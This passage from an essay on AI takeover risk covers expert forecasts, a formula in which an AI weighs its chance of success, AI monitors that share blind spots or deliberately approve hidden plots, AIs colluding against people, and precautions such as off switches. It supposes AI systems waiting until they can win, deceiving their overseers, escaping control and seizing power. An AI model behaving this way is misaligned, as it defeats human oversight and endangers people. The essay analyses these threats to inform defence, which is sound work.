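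The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and found the worried group through the effective altruism movement and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The participants' estimates show how far apart the two camps are, not what experts in general believe. An earlier tournament, which Hadshar describes, drew on a broader group of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts prompted the collaboration.

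Participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, though the models that Anthropic investigated were not trying to gain lasting control.

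The newest figures come from a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

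| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts put the risk over the century five times higher in the rapid scenario, which is the closest any panel has come to estimating how much AI's ability adds to the risk. But rapid progress would also give governments and companies less time to adapt, which gave the experts another reason to fear it. The estimates also include mass deaths caused by people who misuse AI, and exclude a takeover in which few people die.

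By late 2026, AI no longer fits the slow scenario in mathematics or software, but it is still far from the rapid scenario in physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel in spring 2026 expected AI to have a greater impact on society than it had expected nine months earlier.

None of these percentages shows how much a forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might have one. One in six is a reasonable level of confidence that a star will come up, because you are sure of only one side, but four in six is also reasonable if someone asks whether a star could come up. CSET recommends giving both figures when uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, as it does with AI. For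 takeover the two would be very far apart, since nobody has shown that any plan would work, but most of the plans an AI might think of can't be ruled out.

### Ability also affects the decision to try

A simple formula shows how ability enters the estimates:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable AI will try to take over. If the attempt has a 5% chance of success, the risk of a takeover is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. With a 50% chance of success the risk is 5%, and with a 95% chance it is 9.5%. In this calculation, going from a weak AI to a very strong one multiplies the risk by 19, but no amount of ability can raise it above 10%.

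The calculation treats the two factors as independent, and they aren't, because better prospects make an attempt more attractive. As explained earlier, an AI that weighs its options tries only if its chance of success is above a threshold. Let the chance of success be *s*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI has goals a takeover would serve and that, if so, its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It then tries with probability 0.2*s*, and the risk is

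0.2*s* × *s* = 0.2*s*².

| Chance of success | Risk if P(attempt) is always 10% | P(attempt) if the AI weighs its chances | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 19% | 18% |

The strong AI is now 361 times as dangerous as the weak one. So two people who agree about AIs' motives could give very different estimates of existential risk just because they disagree about AIs' abilities.

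An AI would decide whether to attempt a takeover based on its own belief about its chances, so an overconfident AI would make more hopeless attempts than the table indicates. A patient AI would give people fewer warnings, since it would wait until it was likely to win.

A low chance of success is also less reassuring if there are many attempts. With twenty independent attempts at 5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But people would tighten security after the first few, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed, unless all the attempts came at once.

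### Defenders with AI of their own

An AI's chance of success depends on its opponents, who will have AI too. Carlsmith stresses in a 2025 essay that by the time the first superintelligence appears, slightly weaker AIs will already have improved computer security and tested the systems that monitor it, and some may be watching it themselves. He finds it unclear how much of an advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

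Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with people who have AI tools. A program that made pictures on its own initiative would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She expects independent AIs to keep an advantage where events move quickly, because using a tool takes a moment, but this delay hardly matters for a single large decision. The chess results are consistent with this, since people did much better against Leela in slow games.

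Defenders' AIs help only if they stay on the defenders' side. Suppose five AIs check a system's work and each notices a hidden plot 60% of the time. All five miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if their mistakes are independent, but 40% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. A checker whose goals favour the plot might deliberately approve it, which would make the supervision worse than having none, because people would trust it.

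Karnofsky expects AIs to cooperate against people if they share goals, but Carlsmith lists several conditions for this. The AIs would need to be able to make deals they could trust, and each would have to prefer its share of a divided world to what it could get by working with humans. In the earlier example, an AI that valued success at 100, the status quo at 60 and failure at 0 needed a better than 60% chance of winning for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. If sharing power with its partners reduced the value of success to 70, it would need a better than about 86% chance. Even copies of one model might not cooperate, because each could want power for itself.

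AIs could also cause trouble without cooperating with each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company's best model escapes human control, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and that model then pursues its own aims as well. Both failures would have to come close together, because if the second came years later, people would have had time to deal with the first.

Carlsmith thinks we may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but mainly because other powerful AIs would be working for us. He therefore expects a more general vulnerability by default, in which people stay in charge only as long as they manage to restrict their AIs or the AIs choose not to seek power.

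### Catastrophe without domination

An AI that could never rule the world might still do enormous harm. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a catastrophe for human society, which is much less than the complete domination in Bostrom's definition. An AI with such power might threaten governments or do great damage in a failed takeover attempt.

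The formula needs another term to include disasters caused by failed takeover attempts. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt, a 5% chance that it succeeds, and a one in five chance that a failed attempt causes a disaster, the risk of such a disaster is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.019, almost four times the 0.005 risk of takeover. Most disasters of this kind would not be existential, since humanity has recovered from terrible wars and plagues. But a takeover attempt could be dangerous even if AI could not hold on to power.

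The 2026 panel expects smaller harms to be far more common. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Respondents most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes, and neither requires a power-seeking AI.

People could also lose control without any person or AI trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, much as a coup leader with obedient AIs would not need willing soldiers. Each step might look sensible, since a company that refused to automate would lose business to competitors that automated.

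Gradual loss of control doesn't require an AI to outwit anyone if people hand over their work to it because it is cheap and good. The evidence about freelance projects and software is therefore more relevant to this risk than the evidence about coups. Several reasons to doubt a violent takeover are also weaker reasons to doubt a gradual loss of control. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett accepts that his argument about everyone fighting back doesn't cover a peaceful, lawful transfer of power. Someone replying to him worried about persuasion, such as an AI devising an ideology as contagious as communism.

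If people lost control gradually, they would have decades to object, and they could keep ownership of the machines, tax them or reserve some decisions for humans. But they might not be able to enforce such rules once they were no longer needed as workers or soldiers. Not every such future would necessarily be a catastrophe. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be catastrophic, perhaps because some of them could imagine living well without being in charge.

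### When precautions have to be ready

If AIs of roughly human ability could take over, given enough copies and access, safeguards have to be in place before companies deploy such systems widely, which they have already begun to do in software and research. But people have a reasonable chance of catching AIs that are no cleverer than themselves. Restricting what each system can reach, checking its work and keeping humans in control of money, weapons and computers could all greatly reduce the risk.

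If takeover needs a mind far beyond the human level, people have more time to prepare, and human-level AIs could help with safety research. But that time could be short, or people could use it badly. MIRI warns that AI services will become more expensive to shut down as the economy comes to depend on them, so a government that waits for clear evidence may find it much harder to act on. Restrictions that work on human-level systems might also fail against a far more capable one, which makes the AI's goals more important.

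If no AI could take over, some of the effort spent on preventing a takeover would be wasted, but the same safeguards also help against criminals, accidents and would-be dictators. Vermeer recommends measures that are worth taking in any case, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

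MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, but its most immediate proposal is an "off switch". Governments would know who is developing the most advanced AI, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. Someone who rejects MIRI's 90% estimate could still want this, because building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it and it would also help with lesser accidents.

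Governments have shown some willingness to intervene. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models after their release. Shortly before that, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

Limiting an AI's access is especially valuable if the AI weighs its chances of success. In the example above, safeguards that cut the chance of success from 50% to 25% would cut the risk from 5% to 1.25%, because an attempt would be half as likely to happen and half as likely to work. Safeguards can only discourage an attempt if the AI knows about them or at least suspects them, though an alarm it doesn't suspect may still catch one. Carlsmith makes a similar point about crime, which societies reduce both by making theft difficult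 and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Resilience limits the damage after other precautions have failed. Spare equipment, stored food and hospitals that can run without the internet would help whether an AI, a person using one or an ordinary fault caused the disruption. These measures take years to put in place, so governments can't safely wait to begin until they know how capable an AI has to be to take over.
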